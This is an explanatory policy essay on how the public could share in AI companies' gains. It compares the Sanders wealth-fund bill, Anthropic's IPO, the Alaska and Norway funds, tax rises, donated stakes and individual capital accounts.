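Most American households own very little stock. In recent years, according to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of households have owned almost nine-tenths of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half have owned about 1%. If AI companies added $1 trillion to household wealth in those proportions, the richest tenth would gain about $26,000 a person and the poorer half about $59 a person. Counting all workplace pensions would narrow the gap somewhat.

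Anthropic's offering in November is the best example so far. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering ever. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of those shares for individual investors. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price, so the offering covered roughly 5% of the company, and individual investors were allotted up to about 1%.

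Earlier owners had already made most of the gains. Before the offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in six years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It raised another $107 billion through the offering and a private sale to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Subtracting both from $1.5 trillion leaves more than $1.2 trillion in gains, which went to founders, employees and private investors before the public could buy. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, so their shareholders gained indirectly.

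The listing does let ordinary savers share in Anthropic's later gains and losses. Revell (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds will give many people with workplace pensions a small holding over time. On the first day of trading, the shares fell 13%, from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close.

Bloomberg is right that listings spread profits more widely than private ownership does. But they spread them in proportion to what people already own.

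### The Sanders payout

Five percent of Sanders's $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

That money is supposed to come from dividends. A company has to pay private shareholders the same dividend per share as it pays the fund, and the fund would own only half the shares. The companies would therefore have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

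Companies in the S&P 500 paid a total of about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together made about $490 billion in profit in their latest financial years ending by January 2026. Their profits have probably grown since, but much of the money comes from advertising, shopping and office software, which the bill would separate from AI.

At Anthropic, the required dividend would be about $90 billion, or 5% of a market value of $1.8 trillion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Even at October's pace, it would take in only $81 billion a year before costs. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to generate spare cash over a full year until 2030. Anthropic could pay the dividend for two or three years from the money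 it has raised, but it has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing.

If the companies paid dividends at the rate typical of large American companies, a little over 1% of their value, the fund would collect about $80 billion a year, enough to give each person roughly $240. Many technology companies prefer to buy back their own shares instead of paying dividends, but a fund that never sold its shares would receive no cash from a buyback.

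Avi-Yonah concludes that the government would have to sell shares to raise revenue, and would eventually have none left. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The first year's sales would push prices down, because they would be worth more than four times Anthropic's record offering. The first sale would also leave the fund with less than half of the votes.

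When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies continued to make no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). He added that the public couldn't lose money because it would get the shares for free. He is right that the Treasury wouldn't lose an investment, but a family that relied on $1,000 a person would still lose income if the checks shrank. The bill could reasonably promise a share of future profits, but the companies can't yet afford the payment Sanders advertises.

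### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites the funds of Alaska and Norway as precedents. Both began with money the government already had a right to, because the oil lay under public land or the seabed. Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into its fund. Norway deposits its government's oil and gas income.

Oil companies owe royalties on what they produce, whether or not they make a profit. The closest equivalent for AI would be a tax on sales. A 5% tax would have raised about $1.7 billion from Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, when it was operating at a loss. But it would also discourage companies from offering cheap services that cost almost as much to provide as they bring in.

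Alaska's payout rule resembles the one in the Sanders bill. State law limits withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value, but the fund can sell assets to raise the money, and the average covers five years. If its investments halved in value for one year, the limit would fall by about 10%. The Sanders bill averages over one year, so a crash in AI shares would reduce the limit much faster.

The size of Alaska's dividend is also a political decision. The state's annual withdrawal comes to more than $5,000 per resident, but in 2025 the state paid each resident $1,000 and spent most of the rest on public services. Congress would also have to choose how much to spend on checks and how much on services. Sanders's figure of $1,000 is based on the whole 5% going to checks, which would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

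Norway's guideline is to spend less, about 3% of its fund a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. At that rate, a $7 trillion American fund would pay about $620 a person a year.

Norway and Alaska both limit how far politicians can direct their funds' investments. Norway's fund buys only foreign assets, spreads its money over thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. Alaska's trustees must invest as a prudent investor would. Under the Sanders bill, the fund would hold half of every large company in one industry, and the commission would have to use its votes for social goals as well as financial ones.

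Politicians can suspend even Norway's rules. In 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's system of ethical exclusions for a review, partly because ministers feared the system might force the fund to sell its shares in big American technology companies.

Norway also runs a budget surplus, as Schrager notes, so it can buy shares without borrowing.

### Four ways to share the gains

Amodei suggested taxes on companies and capital gains in June, and Roll Call also quotes him as suggesting "universal capital accounts". OpenAI's April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, preferred a public wealth fund. The main designs compare as follows.

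| Design | Possible revenue | When the public gets it | Risk to the public | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tax on profits or capital gains | About $14 billion a year for each point on the corporate rate | When companies make profits or owners sell | Revenue falls in a slump | None |
| Donated 5% non-voting stakes in six companies | Less than $10 billion a year in dividends | When companies pay dividends or the government sells | The shares lose value | None |
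| Fund that buys shares across the whole market | About $30 billion a year for each $1 trillion borrowed | After years of investment returns | Losses on borrowed money | Small, and the fund could give up its votes |
| Individual capital accounts | Depends on the deposits | When the owner may withdraw | Each owner bears the losses | Usually none, because fund managers vote |

The first row uses the Congressional Budget Office's rough estimate that each percentage point of corporate tax raises $14 billion. Raising the $350 billion that Sanders wants would therefore take 25 more points, bringing the corporate rate to 46%, even if companies didn't respond by investing less or moving profits abroad. The increase would also fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI. A higher capital gains tax would give founders another reason not to sell.

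Hill and Menke estimate that donated stakes would be worth $800 billion, but the dividends would come to less than $30 a person each year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares that would suit this design. These shares otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary shares, and business partners hold most of them. They generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so the government could sell them easily.

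A fund that bought the whole market would also gain if most of the profits from AI went to the banks and drug companies that use it. The third row assumes that the government borrows at 4% and earns 7%. A 30% fall in share prices would cost the government $300 billion for each $1 trillion invested.

The United States already has a version of individual accounts. Trump Accounts give $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the American stock market. At 7% a year, it would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years. Munis cites a Semafor report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favors using AI shares to fund these accounts. Dividing $800 billion of donated shares among about 73 million children would give each almost $11,000. This plan would do nothing for a 45-year-old who lost a job to AI next year, and a tax that paid for unemployment benefits would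 help that person much sooner.

Companies can also share the gains on their own terms. In October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that the company will own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund could make donations or pay particular groups directly. With the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' donations, about 20% of the company's shares would go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public instead. At the market value after the first day of trading, 5% would be worth about $265 per American. Anthropic's plan avoids giving the government an interest in its profits, but the public has no right to the money and no say in who gets it.

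### Repeal, avoidance and votes

Defenders of ownership reply that a later Congress can repeal a tax. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%. But a later Congress could also sell the Sanders fund's shares or spend the proceeds, because the fund would be set up by an ordinary law. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its fund, but the Sanders fund would have no similar protection. An annual check might still be harder to abolish than a tax, since every voter would notice if it stopped. Alaska's politicians have cut their fund's dividend many times but have never ended it.

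Tax avoidance is a better argument for government ownership because, as CEPR argued, a company can't pay its other shareholders without paying the government too. But a company can decide not to pay shareholders at all. Amazon has never paid a dividend, and Alphabet and Meta started only in 2024. A fund that couldn't sell its shares might wait decades for money that a tax would collect every year.

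A tax also gives the public no vote. Avi-Yonah agrees with Sanders that control is important, but he would get it through a golden share. He also warns that politicians might avoid taking a stake because voters might blame the government if a company it partly owned did serious harm. A supporter of public control could answer that voters should have an official to blame.
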